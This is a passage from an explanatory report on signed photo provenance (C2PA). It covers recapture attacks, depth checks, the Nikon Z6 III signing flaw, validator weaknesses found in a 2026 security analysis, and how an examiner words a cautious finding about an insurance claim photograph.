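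The proposed remedy is to obtain both the photograph and the depth from one sensor. Many recent phones have dual-pixel sensors, which record two slightly different views of a scene from the same light that forms the photograph. Software can estimate depth from the difference between the views, much as a person does with two eyes, and check whether that depth fits the picture. In experiments by Ishizue and colleagues, this defence caught every recapture and rejected no genuine images. The result is encouraging, but the earlier depth checks also looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them.

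### Sony's 3D verification

Photographers can already buy cameras that support a depth check. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* explains that a digital signature can't show whether a picture is of a real subject or an image on a high-definition monitor. Supported Sony cameras therefore record depth information along with the picture. Because both come from the same sensor along the same line of sight, the design should avoid the two-sensor weakness. Sony calls the check highly accurate but gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so a newsroom can't work out how much confidence to place in a pass.

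The check runs on Sony's website after someone uploads the file. A newsroom with an ordinary C2PA validator can read the editing history, but needs a subscription to Sony's service to see the depth result. Photographers can also share a link to a report that anyone can open. The service for news organisations covers video and still images, though one supported video camera lacks the depth check. As of December 2026, the version for individual photographers covers only still images.

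Sony says that its service verifies how a photo was created but does not verify "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

Gregory noted that Apple has not said whether its fraud analysis looks for recaptures. If the analysis checks only whether the pixels match the sensor that signed them, a recapture will pass, because that sensor did record them. Apple would be well placed to check for recaptures too, since Scoop used a depth sensor that Apple was already building into iPhones in 2022.

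### What the signature still costs a forger

Park and colleagues argue that recapture makes signed capture only as secure as the detectors behind it. For a single photograph, this is largely correct. If no detector can tell the television from a roof, the signature shows that a camera took the picture but adds no support for the claim about the storm. The mathematical limit on detection applies here too, although a camera that measures depth gives the detector more information than pixels alone.

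The forger still has less freedom than with an unsigned file. Once the camera has signed a recapture, retouching it to hide a flaw would invalidate the signature or leave an entry in the editing history. The forger also needs a physical camera and display. Liu and colleagues consider that cost modest, and a second fake needs little more equipment than the first, but the requirement does hinder people who would otherwise generate thousands of forgeries.

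Practising is riskier for a forger if the defender keeps the detector private. Anyone can download Scoop's software and test fakes against it. Sony's check runs on its website, so a forger has to upload failures to learn which fakes pass, and each failure comes from a real camera. Park and colleagues suggest watching for an unusual number of recaptures. Their attack needed at least several hundred recaptures to prepare, though they expect better methods to need far fewer. A forger could also keep the practice pictures on the camera. To see them, a manufacturer would have to monitor everything its customers photograph, which would seriously intrude on honest photographers.

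Revocation could raise the cost further. Suppose a forger makes *n* recaptures, and investigators expose each one with probability *r*, independently of the others. If they can reject only the pictures they expose, then on average

*n*(1 − *r*)

forgeries survive. If exposing one lets the manufacturer revoke every image from that camera, a forgery survives only when all the others do, and the average falls to

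*n*(1 − *r*)ⁿ

With ten forgeries and a 15% chance of exposing each, the average number that remain trusted drops from 8.5 to about 2. With one forgery, the two formulas give the same answer. A careful forger would therefore use each camera once, and revocation would add the price of a camera to the cost of every forgery. That would make many small insurance frauds unprofitable, but it is a minor expense for someone trying to steal millions or discredit a politician. Revocation may also come after the insurer has paid or the election is over.

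The calculation also assumes that the manufacturer can connect the forgeries to one camera. Apple can, but Google has deliberately made it impossible to link a Pixel owner's photographs. And a detector's alarm alone can't count as exposure. At a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, an honest photographer with 100 signed pictures would have an 89% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. A manufacturer that revoked cameras after a single alarm would soon revoke most of its honest customers' cameras.

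### Real people and real objects

Even a perfect depth check would establish only that the camera was pointed at something solid. The homeowner could make the hole in her roof with a crowbar, photograph it and send the adjuster a picture that passes every test described so far. The picture would accurately show the hole, but her explanation of what caused it would be false.

The same applies to a crowd of hired protesters or a deliberate collision between two cars. A better camera doesn't help in these cases, because when an actor pretends to be injured, the camera records the performance accurately. Analyzing the pixels or the depth map can't reveal who paid the actor.

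Signed photographs can limit what the homeowner can claim. If one shows the roof intact on Monday and another shows the hole on Wednesday, the damage must have happened in between. The hole can't be an old one, but someone could have made it with a crowbar on Tuesday night. To tell whether a crowbar or the storm caused it, the adjuster needs evidence from outside the photographs, such as the marks on the broken timber, the wind speed at a nearby weather station or the state of the neighbours' roofs. Pictures by people who don't know each other can also help, because whoever staged the event would have to deceive or recruit all of them.

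Someone who stages an attack for the press also doesn't need to own a signing camera, because a photojournalist will bring one and sign the pictures in good faith. If investigators later uncover the hoax, revoking the photojournalist's camera would discredit years of honest work without penalizing the person who staged the attack.

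## When a device signs data its sensor did not capture

A forger who photographs a television or damages her own roof still has to put something in front of the camera. She can avoid this by getting a valid signature on data the sensor never captured. To do that, she can either steal the device's private key or get the device itself to sign the data.

### Key theft and key misuse

A stolen signing key works on any device. If the homeowner could copy the key out of her phone, she could sign thousands of generated pictures on a laptop, even after the phone had received every security update or been destroyed. The only remedy would be to stop trusting the key. ElcomSoft demonstrated this kind of failure in 2010 and 2011, when it extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras.

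Misusing a device is more limited than extracting its key, because the forger needs the device for every false signature and a software update can stop the misuse. But misuse can take far less skill. Extracting a key from a modern security chip may require a laboratory, while anyone who owns the right camera model can exploit a flaw in one of its ordinary features.

Good cryptography can stop an attacker from forging a device's signature, but not from getting the device to sign false data. In the usual definition of a secure signature scheme, an attacker may ask the signer to sign any messages *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ, and wins only by producing a valid signature on some other message. Signatures on the requested messages don't count as forgeries, on the assumption that the signer meant to sign them. But an attacker who gets a camera to sign a false image has succeeded without forging a signature.

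Signed capture therefore needs a further property. If *x* is what the sensor recorded and *P* is the processing that the designers allow, the device should sign an image *m* only when

*m* = *P*(*x*)

No signature algorithm can guarantee this, because the algorithm receives a hash of *m* and no information about *x*. The guarantee has to come from the design of everything between the sensor and the key.

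On a PC, for instance, a chip called the Trusted Platform Module can keep a key from leaving the machine, but Young and colleagues warn that an unauthorized program may still be able to get signatures from the chip. Such a program could sign data in the user's name. It could also get around an application's restrictions, for example by making an AI image generator produce something it would normally block.

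Young and colleagues describe two components that would make local signing safer. One stores the key securely. The other is a protected program that assembles the manifest, signs it and attaches it to the file, so that no other software can interfere between those steps. Manufacturers could build both with existing technology. But even a perfectly protected signing program will sign a false image if the software that feeds it delivers one.

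### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware version 2.00 for its Z6 III mirrorless camera. The update made the Z6 III the first Nikon product to support the company's Authenticity Service, which is based on the C2PA standard. Nikon intended the service mainly for media organizations and for creators whose work requires a high level of trust.

Nikon's photo authentication service lasted about a week. Adam Horshack, a photographer who contributes to the website Nikon Rumors, discovered that a feature for combining several exposures into one picture would accept image data from outside the camera, and that the camera would sign the result as its own photograph. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that he bypassed the camera's cryptography without having to break it. He later obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated picture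 of a pug flying a commercial jet. The camera had signed a digital copy of that picture rather than a photograph of a screen, so there was no recapture for a detector to find.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to the company's notices in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) and *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. It then told everyone who had registered, by email, that it would invalidate all certificates issued since the launch and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". heise's *Photo news* adds that Nikon switched off online verification for all its cameras, not only the Z6 III.

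Some cameras could still sign after the suspension. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension prevented new users from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep using it until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which then removed the certificate. A forger therefore had reason to stay disconnected, though an honest photographer would probably connect eventually.

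The repair has taken much longer than the word "suspended" implied. The service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). heise had expected a permanent fix to require new firmware. Firmware 2.01 for the Z6 III came out in October 2026, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) doesn't mention authenticity, only lenses, menus and exposure faults.

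### Why Nikon revoked every certificate

Invalidating everything was hard on the service's first customers, most of whom had presumably signed only real photographs, but it is difficult to see what else Nikon could have done. If a thief copies a key on a known date, investigators can still trust pictures independently time-stamped before the theft. The flaw in the Z6 III, however, had existed since the service began, so no signed pictures predated it. A firmware fix alone would not have been enough because, as Horshack noted, pictures already signed through the flaw would still have passed validation.

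heise thinks that few forged photographs are likely to have circulated, because hardly anyone was using signed photographs yet and the extent of the problem took weeks to become known. That is plausible, but the number of forgeries in circulation isn't the right measure of what the flaw did to the signature's value as evidence. That value depends on how often forgers can get a signature, compared with how often honest people have one.

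Suppose a fraction *p* of the photographs an insurer receives are fake. If a genuine photograph has a valid signature with probability *s* and a fake has one with probability *q*, then the share of signed photographs that are fake is

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

Suppose that 100 of the insurer's 10,000 photographs are fake and that half of the genuine ones are signed. If forgers can get a false signature for one of the 100 fakes, only one of the 4,951 signed photographs is fake, or 0.02%, so a signature is excellent evidence that a photograph is genuine. If they can get signatures for half of the fakes, 50 of the 5,000 signed photographs are fake. That is 1%, the same as in the whole pile, so a signature no longer makes a photograph more likely to be genuine.

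The probability *q* depends on the easiest way to produce a false signature, not on the best-protected part. If only a well-equipped laboratory can produce one, *q* may be tiny for roof claims, though not for a forgery worth millions. If a flaw in a camera that anyone can buy becomes public, *q* could rise sharply within a week.

### Who administers the device

The easiest way to make a device sign data its sensor did not capture differs between phones, cameras, PCs and cloud services, mostly because different people decide what software runs on them. Young and colleagues consider a signing service in a data centre the safest. It has many layers of technical protection, but they think the most important safeguard is that its administrators want it to work properly and can be trusted to make sure it does.

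On a PC, the administrator is usually the owner, who may also be the forger. Young and colleagues think protecting a signing program from that person would mean redesigning most applications. Parts of each application might have to run inside a secure enclave, with protected channels from the sensors. The system might also have to accept requests only from a fixed list of programs and refuse any statement the user typed in.

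Phones are easier to protect. Android and iOS can detect whether a phone is "rooted", meaning that someone has taken full administrative control of it. Both can also run an application in an environment that is well protected from other applications and from the phone's owner. In this sense, the manufacturer administers the homeowner's phone.

Photographers have no administrator account on their cameras, and the manufacturer writes all the software. Cameras vary more than phones, though the two seem similar in this respect. Young and colleagues distinguish cheap compact cameras from high-end models, which may include secure chips or protected zones. Cameras can also stay offline for a long time, as PetaPixel's account of the Z6 III shows.

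A photographer's employer may provide some of the missing supervision. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organizations that issues certificates and trusted time-stamps for its professional EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II cameras. An agency that owns its photographers' cameras can require them to install updates, which an insurer cannot require of its customers. The agency also risks its reputation if one of the cameras signs a fake.

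| System | Who decides what software runs on it | Who can handle the hardware | Likeliest source of a false signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | The manufacturer, unless someone has rooted the phone | The owner | A flaw in the operating system or the camera application |
| Camera | The manufacturer | The photographer, and any employer that owns the camera | A flaw in a feature that handles the image before signing |
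| PC | The owner | The owner | A signing program that the owner has modified |
| Cloud service | The operator's staff | The operator's staff | A dishonest or careless administrator, or a false upload |

Cloud signing works for AI-generated pictures because the service that signs them also made them. Moving all signing to the cloud would not by itself authenticate photographs. If the homeowner uploads a picture of her roof for signing, the service can confirm only that it received the picture, unless something on her phone has already tied the pixels to a sensor. Apple's cloud can authenticate a photograph because the sensor's signature arrives with it.

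Young and colleagues accept that local signing will be necessary in many high-risk situations, including where internet access is unreliable. But they expect it to attach misleading provenance to some files, and they worry that these mistakes will damage the reputation of provenance signed in the cloud. They consider high-confidence results infeasible when a conventional offline camera adds the provenance, and call secure enclaves in the device's hardware essential.

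The Nikon case suggests that an enclave is necessary but not sufficient. An enclave that protected only the key would still have signed the pug image. To prevent that, the compositing feature would have had to run inside the enclave and check where its images came from.

### Physical access to server enclaves

Cloud services have enclaves too. A company that doesn't fully trust a data centre's operator can rent a server whose processor keeps the company's program and data apart from the operator's software. Before sending confidential data, the company asks for an attestation that the processor is genuine and is running the right program in the enclave.

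In 2025, several academic groups showed that someone with physical access to such a server could defeat this attestation. The company could then receive valid evidence that its program was protected when it was not. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, replied that such physical attacks are outside their threat model, the set of attackers a design is meant to withstand.

That reply is reasonable for a company that signs images in its own guarded building, since anyone tampering with the hardware would have to be inside. It is less satisfactory for customers who chose an enclave because they did not trust the operator, since the operator's staff can open the machine. These customers still have to rely on locked rooms, background checks and contracts.

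Signed capture can't rely on a threat model that excludes physical attacks, because the homeowner has her phone for as long as she likes and can open it without anyone noticing. If a phone or camera can't withstand tampering by its owner, its signature can't support her claim against an insurer who suspects her, even if the same technology works well behind a locked door.

### Checking what reaches the key

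Apple argues that certifying a picture requires a chain of trust that covers both the sensor and the software that interprets what it captured. On the Z6 III, one feature was outside that chain. Michael J. Hußmann, quoted by heise from the magazine *Docma*, says that a picture's creation can be documented securely only when the camera stores the file. Horshack's demonstration suggests that even this may be too late, because the outside data was already in the picture by then.

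If the sensor signs its own output, as the iPhone 18 Pro's does in Reference mode, data from elsewhere lacks a valid signature and later stages can reject it. But that signature covers only untouched sensor data, not a picture the camera builds from several exposures. Camera makers could instead keep features that combine exposures and have the camera sign a picture only if it can establish that its own sensor captured every part. That rule would have prevented the camera from signing the pug picture, but designers would have to apply it to every feature that handles an image, including those they add later.

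A feature that lets a camera sign data its sensor did not capture is easy to miss. Nikon's cameras had offered multiple exposures for years before the Z6 III began signing pictures, and Horshack had used the feature to overlay composition grids on his own photographs. Nobody had a reason to treat it as a security risk until Nikon added signatures, because unsigned pictures came with no guarantee of how they were made.

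heise proposes that camera makers examine each other's new firmware for such gaps before release, even if that delays new products. The timing of the Nikon case supports the idea. Nikon confirmed the fault eight days after the release, and the person who found it was a customer with no inside access. A rival's engineers, given the same firmware a month earlier, would have had a fair chance of finding it too. Companies may be reluctant to show unreleased features to competitors, though, and an independent laboratory could do the same work.

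Nikon has also been developing a watermark with the news agency Agence France-Presse, which heise says will keep a picture's origin verifiable after someone has removed its metadata. The watermark would not stop a camera from signing a picture its sensor did not capture. If the same firmware adds the watermark, a camera that wrongly signs a picture will probably also watermark it, and the false watermark will be harder to remove than the signature in the metadata.

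### Updates, revocation and statistical checks

Prompt updates prevent further misuse only on devices that install them. A manufacturer can press owners to update by issuing certificates that expire quickly and refusing to renew them for outdated firmware. If certificates last 30 days, a camera whose owner avoids updates can produce false signatures for at most 30 days after the manufacturer stops renewing, provided that an independent time-stamp establishes the date of each signature. Shorter certificates would reduce this period, but cameras without internet access would also lose the ability to sign sooner. Even with 30-day certificates, a reporter who spends six weeks offline would be unable to sign for about the last two weeks.

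Young and colleagues want certificates to indicate how secure a device is. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification allows this for manifests that a device creates and signs offline. A viewer's software could then treat a signature from a weakly protected device with more caution. This information should help with known weaknesses, such as a PC whose owner can modify the signing program. It wouldn't have helped much in late August 2025, just after Nikon released the firmware, because a security level reflects what assessors know about a design, and nobody had yet reported the flaw.

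Revocation invalidates false signatures that already exist, but only if validators check for it, and many did not in Nikon's case. How narrowly a manufacturer can revoke depends on the failure. If one camera's key is stolen, the manufacturer can revoke that key without affecting other cameras. Apple's ability to revoke all the images from a single sensor suits this case well. A design flaw affects every camera of the model, so to revoke one sensor at a time, the manufacturer would have to find the misused cameras among all those it had sold. Nikon avoided this search by invalidating every signature.

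Statistical checks could help identify signed images that the device's sensor did not capture. Apple's scores for its images and sensors are only probabilities, as Gregory notes, while the signature check gives a yes or a no. The two kinds of check complement each other because a signature made with a stolen or misused key is mathematically valid, but the pixels it covers may lack the noise and other characteristics of the sensor that supposedly recorded them. To pass both checks, a forger would have to imitate that particular sensor as well as fool the device.

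Most camera makers can't do what Apple does, because their customers' photographs never pass through their servers. A newsroom can do some of it by keeping reference pictures from each of its own cameras and comparing their sensor noise with that of any doubtful signed picture. The newsroom would then be testing whether one known camera took the picture, which is much easier than deciding whether a picture of unknown origin is fake.

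### How each failure comes to light

Horshack found the Nikon flaw by experimenting with the camera, not by noticing a suspicious photograph in circulation. The signed pictures offered few clues beyond their content. His picture of a pug came out in two tones because he had not finished the colour conversion, and an editor might have questioned the colours or the subject. A forger with more time and a plausible subject would have left neither clue. Better signs of forgery would have been a noise pattern that did not match the camera's, or signed details, such as the focal length, that did not fit the perspective in the picture.

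A copied key may be detected when it is used in ways that a single camera could not be. For example, the same camera might appear to take pictures in Lisbon and Nairobi within an hour, or to keep signing pictures after its owner has reported it destroyed. Detecting this requires a way to link the pictures to one device, and Apple's revocation service keeps the record needed to do so. Google deliberately prevents such links on the Pixel 10 by using a new key for every photograph, so two photographs from a Pixel with the same public key would also be a sign of trouble.

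If a PC's owner modifies the signing program, the finished file may contain no trace of the change. An insurer or bank has a better chance of noticing if it requests an attestation of the PC's software, since the PC may be unable to provide one or may report a program that nobody recognizes. An honest customer's old computer would also be unable to provide one, so a missing attestation justifies asking for other evidence but not accusing the customer.

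A compromised server enclave is harder to detect remotely, because its attestation is no longer reliable. The customer may receive a correct signature from a genuine processor and still be unable to tell whether anyone has opened the case. Signs of tampering, such as a broken seal, an unexplained restart or a visit missing from the log, are found on site, and the people best placed to see them work for the operator.

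## Checking a signature and reporting what it proves

An adjuster who receives a signed photograph can't inspect the phone that signed it. He has the file and a validator, which runs several checks and usually summarizes the results as a badge or a line of text. The badge may not show that the validator skipped a check.

Under version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (C2PA, 2026), a manifest can be Trusted even if nobody has checked whether the signer's certificate was revoked. The specification defines three states for a manifest. A Well-Formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A Valid manifest also has a correct signature, made while the signer's certificate was in force. A Trusted manifest is Valid, and its signer's certificate leads to an authority on the validator's trust list. The validator also issues success, failure and informational codes. If it skips the revocation check with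 the certificate's issuer, it records this with an informational code, which doesn't by itself lower the manifest's state.

### Eight checks

The table lists the checks in an order that suits a person reading the results, but software has to examine the time-stamp before checking the certificate, because the certificate checks depend on it.

| Check | What a failure shows | What a failure leaves open |
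|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file doesn't match the manifest | Whether someone altered the picture, a service recompressed it, or the validator found the wrong manifest |
| Signature | The signed statements or the signature changed after signing | Who changed them, and whether the picture is false |
| Certificate chain and trust list | The validator doesn't recognize the signer | Whether the signer is a forger or an honest party missing from that list |
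| Revocation | The issuer no longer vouches for the certificate | Whether this picture is one of the false ones |
| Time-stamp | The file has no reliable latest time | When the device signed it |
| Assurance level | A low level means weak protection for the signing process | Whether anyone exploited the weakness |
| Unsigned parts | Anyone could have changed these parts without breaking the signature | Whether anyone did |
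| Edit history | Part of the history is missing or doesn't check out | Whether the unknown edits matter |

If a manifest isn't Valid, C2PA advises software not to display its data, or to warn viewers not to attribute the data to the signer. The adjuster should then treat the photograph as unsigned, not as fake.

Two validators that are both working correctly can give different results for the same signature if their trust lists differ. C2PA publishes a list of certificate authorities that every validator must include, but users may add others. A newsroom's validator may therefore recognize a freelancer's certificate that an insurer's validator does not.

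The edit history is harder to check. After a crop, the validator can compare the newer manifest's hash with the current pixels, but the original pixels are gone, so it can't test the older manifest's hash. C2PA requires the editing program to validate the original when opening it and to record the results, and the adjuster has to rely on that record. Later programs are allowed to remove some statements from the history, but not the list of edits or the hash. Even an intact list can be incomplete, since version 2.3 only recommends that programs declare whether they have listed every edit.

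Revocation is the hardest result to interpret. Just before signing, a signing program can request its certificate's status from the issuer and attach the response, so the validator doesn't need a network connection. But the response reflects only what the issuer knew that day. If someone discovers a flaw a week later, the attached status will still be "good", and the specification lets the validator accept it without checking further.

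If the validator asks the issuer and learns that the certificate was revoked, a signature with a trusted time-stamp from before the revocation can still be valid. False signatures from the Nikon Z6 III could therefore remain valid unless the issuer dated the revocation back to the launch.

### The 2026 security analysis

In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, published what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and the programme that certifies C2PA products. They judged the system against five goals, of which C2PA claims only the first two:

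1. Claim integrity: validators can detect tampering with the signed statements.
2. Weak file integrity: validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.
3. Timestamp agreement: the signing device and the validator agree on the time-stamp.
4. Validator consistency: validators that use the same version and trust lists reach the same result.
5. Strong file integrity: validators can detect a change to any part of the file.

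The researchers used a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer for the formal part of the study. A user describes a protocol's messages and what one honest party has observed. The program then searches for every essentially different sequence of events that could explain the observation, assuming that an adversary can intercept and replace messages but can't break the cryptography. UMBC's *Talk* (2026), an announcement of the work by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, reports that a validator that accepts a claim always agrees with the signing device about the signed statements but may not agree about the time-stamp.

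The order of the signatures explains why. The device signs the claim first, which gives the signature *s*. The time-stamping authority then uses its own key *k*ₜ to sign a hash of *s* together with the time *T*:

*τ* = Sign(*k*ₜ, (*H*(*s*), *T*))

Because nothing in a signature depends on the time-stamp derived from it, a different time-stamp on the same signature is equally valid, and a validator can't determine which came first. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the time-stamp on a signed image, and validators displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original.

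This does less damage than it may seem to. An honest authority stamps only the present time, so a replacement time-stamp should be later than the original, and the signature did exist by then. Version 2.3 also rejects a claim if the trusted time falls outside the certificate's validity period. A replacement can make an old picture look recent to someone who reads the time-stamp as the moment of capture, but the original time-stamp didn't show that moment either. Honest photographers face a more serious harm, because an opponent can produce a second copy with a different date and use the conflict to cast doubt on both. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting time-stamped statements inside the signed data, where nobody could swap them unnoticed.

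The findings on revocation matter more. Many validators that C2PA had certified as conforming did not check properly for revoked certificates, and some went on accepting certificates known to be compromised. The researchers tested an AI-generated image that Horshack had signed with his Nikon. They say Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator called the signature valid, while another conforming validator, Verifieddit, called it invalid. Neither reported the revocation, which was the most important reason to reject the image.

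Golaszewski and colleagues blame such contradictions on missing version numbers, permissive rules and weak certification. A validator has to support only one version of the specification, and it may ignore anything from a version it doesn't support and process the rest as if that part were absent. Certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products, without anyone examining how the products work or their source code. Young and colleagues, whose employer, Microsoft, co-founded C2PA, describe the same programme as a transparent, industry-wide assurance process, but that description is hard to reconcile with the two validators' answers about the Nikon image.

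The fifth goal fails because C2PA lets a manufacturer leave parts of a file out of the hash. C2PA allows this for privacy, since an owner may want to remove a location after taking a picture. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts GPS coordinates in an unsigned part. When the researchers changed the coordinates in one photograph, the signature remained valid and a conforming validator displayed the false location. A separate signature on the location would let an owner delete it without letting anyone replace it, and the researchers suggest a remedy of this kind.

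Signed files can also become unverifiable with age. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. A validator can accept a signature after the signer's certificate expires only if a trusted time-stamp survives with the file. Without one, it compares the certificate's dates with today's date and rejects the signature. C2PA's *Security Considerations* states that validators can check manifests indefinitely, but this is true only for files that keep such a time-stamp. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature that fails after 12 months is of little use to them.

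Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals, but their conclusion about the first needs a qualification. In February they announced that C2PA makes tampering with signed statements evident, and the formal analysis supports that when the signing key is safe. Their April conclusion also takes into account cases where validators accept a compromised key. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, which is sound advice for anyone who would rely on a badge. An examiner who checks revocation separately and reads the individual codes can avoid many of these failures.

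### What later versions changed

C2PA has responded most clearly in its specifications. Version 2.3, dated 5 January 2026, gives software the option to declare which version it followed and which trust list it used, which should make contradictory results easier to explain. With the same release, C2PA's certification programme began enforcing security levels for signing certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues confirm that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but write that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

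Version 2.3 did not fix the main weaknesses. The online revocation check is still optional, although a validator that skips it must issue a code. Manufacturers may still exclude parts of a file from the hash, and version 2.3 allows this with another hashing method. The validator issues a code for these exclusions too, but the code helps only if the adjuster's software shows it to him.

C2PA makes the revocation check optional because asking an issuer about one certificate can reveal which file somebody is examining. A journalist checking a leaked video might not want the issuer to know. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could download a list of all revoked certificates, which reveals nothing about the file. C2PA forbids signing software to use such lists because they can be large and slow to download. Apple's phones already check reference images against stored lists, so the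 method can work. It would be harder for Google, whose phones use a new certificate for every photograph, because revoking one popular model could add millions of entries to the list.

Skipping the revocation check doesn't make validation private. McCollum (2026) explains in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* that websites that verify files receive the whole file, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Even validation on the user's own computer sent a request to a server every minute during a session.

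### Why most genuine files arrive without a signature

All these checks need a manifest, and most files arrive without one. The *Security Considerations* state that C2PA offers no protection against complete removal of the manifest. Removal is often accidental. Epstein notes in *C2PA and media authentication* that a manifest survives only if every program and platform that handles the file preserves it.

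Professional organizations lose manifests too. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, reports that Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but the specialized editing programs that newsrooms use do not. Media asset managers, video servers and encoders also need to support it. Kodera's tasks for broadcasters include auditing what their content systems keep and measuring how many manifests survive the workflow.

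The survival rate determines what a missing signature means. If a fraction *a* of genuine photographs have a signature at capture and the steps on the way to the viewer preserve it with probabilities *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ, the fraction that arrive signed is

*a* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Suppose that 30% of the insurer's honest customers have phones that sign photographs, and that every photograph passes through a photo editor, a messaging service and the insurer's upload form, each of which preserves 60% of manifests. Only 6.5% of genuine photographs then arrive signed. If 100 of 10,000 photographs are fake and none of the fakes has a signature, a missing signature raises the chance that a photograph is fake from 1% to 1.07%. If 99% of genuine photographs arrived signed, a missing signature would raise it to about 50%. A missing signature may become informative, but an insurer that treats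 it as evidence of fakery now will mostly suspect honest people.

A missing manifest is not evidence that a picture is free of AI. Epstein notes that AI tools are currently the most common source of C2PA data, and anyone who wants to hide that a picture came from one has a reason to remove the data.

From January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for provenance data, which should help more of that data survive. But Young and colleagues warn that the requirement's phrase "widely adopted specifications" could include unsigned EXIF metadata. A platform might then display a false date beside a signed one, and users would not know which to believe.

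### Reversal attacks

Viewers can also reach a false conclusion when every check works and every signed statement is true. In one of the reversal attacks that Young and colleagues describe, someone uses AI to make a trivial edit to an authentic photograph. The editing tool signs an accurate statement that AI modified part of the picture. A website then shows only an "AI" label, and viewers conclude that the whole event is invented. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because the signed statement is accurate. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit occurred, with a small copy of the original where possible. Viewers could then see, for example, that the tool had changed a patch of sky but not a damaged roof.

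In the opposite attack, somebody steals or misuses a certificate to sign a false statement that a camera captured an AI-generated picture. A careful validator can catch this only after somebody reports the problem and the trust lists or revocation records reflect it. Young and colleagues acknowledge that until then, even their preferred kind of validator may display the false statement.

A third attack changes the date in unsigned metadata so that a photograph of a current massacre seems old, or a photograph of an old disaster seems recent. Validators can counter this by ignoring unsigned dates. The attack is another reason to worry about platforms displaying those dates.

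### Recovering a manifest from a watermark

Young and colleagues propose linking each manifest to a watermark. The program that creates a picture encodes an identification number in small, invisible changes to the pixels, and a database stores the manifest under that number. If a platform strips the manifest, a validator can read the number from the pixels and retrieve the stored copy. The US National Security Agency and its partner agencies have described a similar system, Durable Content Credentials, which also uses soft hashes, also called fingerprints.

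Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of outcomes for the manifest, watermark and fingerprint to decide which results the public should see. Twenty gave high confidence, either because the file still had its manifest and every check passed, or because the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. They recommend that public tools consider showing only these results and reserve weaker ones, such as a possible fingerprint match, for forensic investigators.

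"High confidence" means that the file is the one somebody signed and that the signer's statements are unchanged, but those statements may still be false. Microsoft can tell whether they are true for pictures that its own secure servers both generated and signed, but the homeowner's phone doesn't meet those conditions. The validation steps that Young and colleagues list include no explicit revocation check, so a tool that followed only those steps could show the signed Nikon image to the public as a high-confidence result.

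The recommendation would also leave many shared pictures without a result. When a messaging service recompresses a photograph, a good watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hashes will differ and the public tool will show nothing. Young and colleagues accept this because a tool that displayed the manifest despite the mismatch would also display it beside doctored copies. But they worry that people will come to distrust authentic pictures without provenance, including evidence of human rights abuses, and suggest that tools may eventually need to show when they can't establish provenance.

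The weaker results would be useful to an adjuster. If a watermark leads him to a manifest whose hash doesn't match, he can check the manifest for a thumbnail of the signed original and compare it with the file he received. He should also report the manifest and watermark results separately, because a file can have both a valid manifest describing a camera photograph and a watermark from an AI generator.

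### Writing the finding

Suppose the homeowner sends the original file from her phone on the Wednesday after the storm. The validator confirms that the hash matches, the signature is correct, and the certificate leads to an authority on C2PA's trust list. A time-stamp from a trusted authority reads 16:40 that day. The manifest lists no edits. The validator displays a green badge above GPS coordinates on the homeowner's street. Two codes that appear only in the detailed results show that the validator skipped the revocation check and that the hash excludes other parts of the file as well as the manifest. The adjuster's examiner finds that the coordinates are in one of those other parts.

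The unchecked revocation status weakens the claim of origin. The image hasn't changed since someone made this signature, whatever the status of the certificate. But if a thief has the key, that someone may be the thief, who could have altered the picture first and signed it afterwards. The examiner can therefore report what the key signed, but not yet that a phone signed it. The unsigned location supports no conclusion about where she took the picture. A fair finding would read:

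> The image matches the hash in a claim signed with the private key for the certificate in the file. That certificate leads to an authority on the current C2PA trust list. A trusted time-stamp shows that the signature existed by 16:40 on Wednesday. The examiner did not establish whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, so they draw no conclusion about which device made the signature. The file contains a location, but the signature does not cover it, so anyone who handled the file could have changed it. The manifest lists no edits. These results do not show when the damage occurred or what caused it.

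The examiner avoids "verified", "authentic" and "trusted photograph" in the finding, because each could lead the adjuster to believe more than the checks support. The examiner gives the time-stamp, 16:40, as a latest time so that the adjuster can't mistake it for the moment of capture. The examiner also says that revocation wasn't checked, because "no evidence of revocation" would be true but would suggest that somebody had looked.

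The examiner should then ask the issuer whether the certificate is good. If the issuer says it is, the report can add that the signature came from a device of the certified kind, as far as the issuer knows on that date. If the issuer has revoked the certificate and the time-stamp doesn't place the signature safely before the problem began, the examiner should set the signature aside and assess the photograph like any unsigned one. The homeowner may simply own a flawed model. To check the location, the adjuster can compare the chimney and the neighbouring houses in the picture with the street itself.

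## Overseeing AI through cameras, meters and other sensors

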